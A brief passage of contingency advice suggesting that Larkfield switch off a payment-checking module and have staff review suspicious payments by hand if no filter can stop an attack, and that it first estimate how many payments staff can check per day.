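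If no filter can stop the attack, Larkfield may have to switch the module off and have staff check suspicious payments by hand. It should find out beforehand how many payments its staff can check in a day.
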